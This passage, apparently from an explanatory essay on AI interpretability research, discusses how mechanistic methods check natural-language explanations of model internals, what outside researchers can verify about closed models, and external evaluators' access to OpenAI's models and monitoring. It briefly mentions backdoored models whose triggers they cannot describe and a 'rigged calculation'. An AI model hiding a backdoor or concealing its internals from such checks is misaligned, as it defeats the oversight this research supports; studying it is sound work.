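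The disagreement is partly about time. If dangerous models may arrive within a few years, a rough tool that works now could matter more than an exact one that works only on small networks. But the rough tool's results still need to be checked by other means. An attribution graph provided that check in the case of the rigged calculation, and the training data did in the language-switching case. A lab that stopped developing mechanistic methods would have fewer ways to detect errors in its translations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a model might be unable to describe a backdoor's trigger even when mechanistic methods can detect it.

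### What outsiders can check

Anyone can download an open model and repeat an experiment on its weights and activations. Outsiders normally see only the text that Claude or GPT produces. Independent evidence about internals is therefore scarcest for the most capable models, and most of what is public comes from the companies that built them.

Anthropic has published much of its method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several NLAs for open models, so others can measure how often the explanations are false, but tests on those models can't confirm the findings about Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Even a model's behaviour can be hard to reproduce outside Anthropic. The experiment with odd and even numbers depended on small details of how the model ran, and it didn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

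Nobody outside the labs knows whether the recent findings about neurons in open models apply to models with unpublished architectures, as testingthewaters points out, though it seems reasonable to expect that some do. Transfer is most plausible for methods that make few assumptions about the architecture. A J-lens, for example, needs only gradients and an unembedding matrix, while a count of neurons per token depends much more on how the developers designed the MLPs and experts.

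Outside researchers may get better access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems on site. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.
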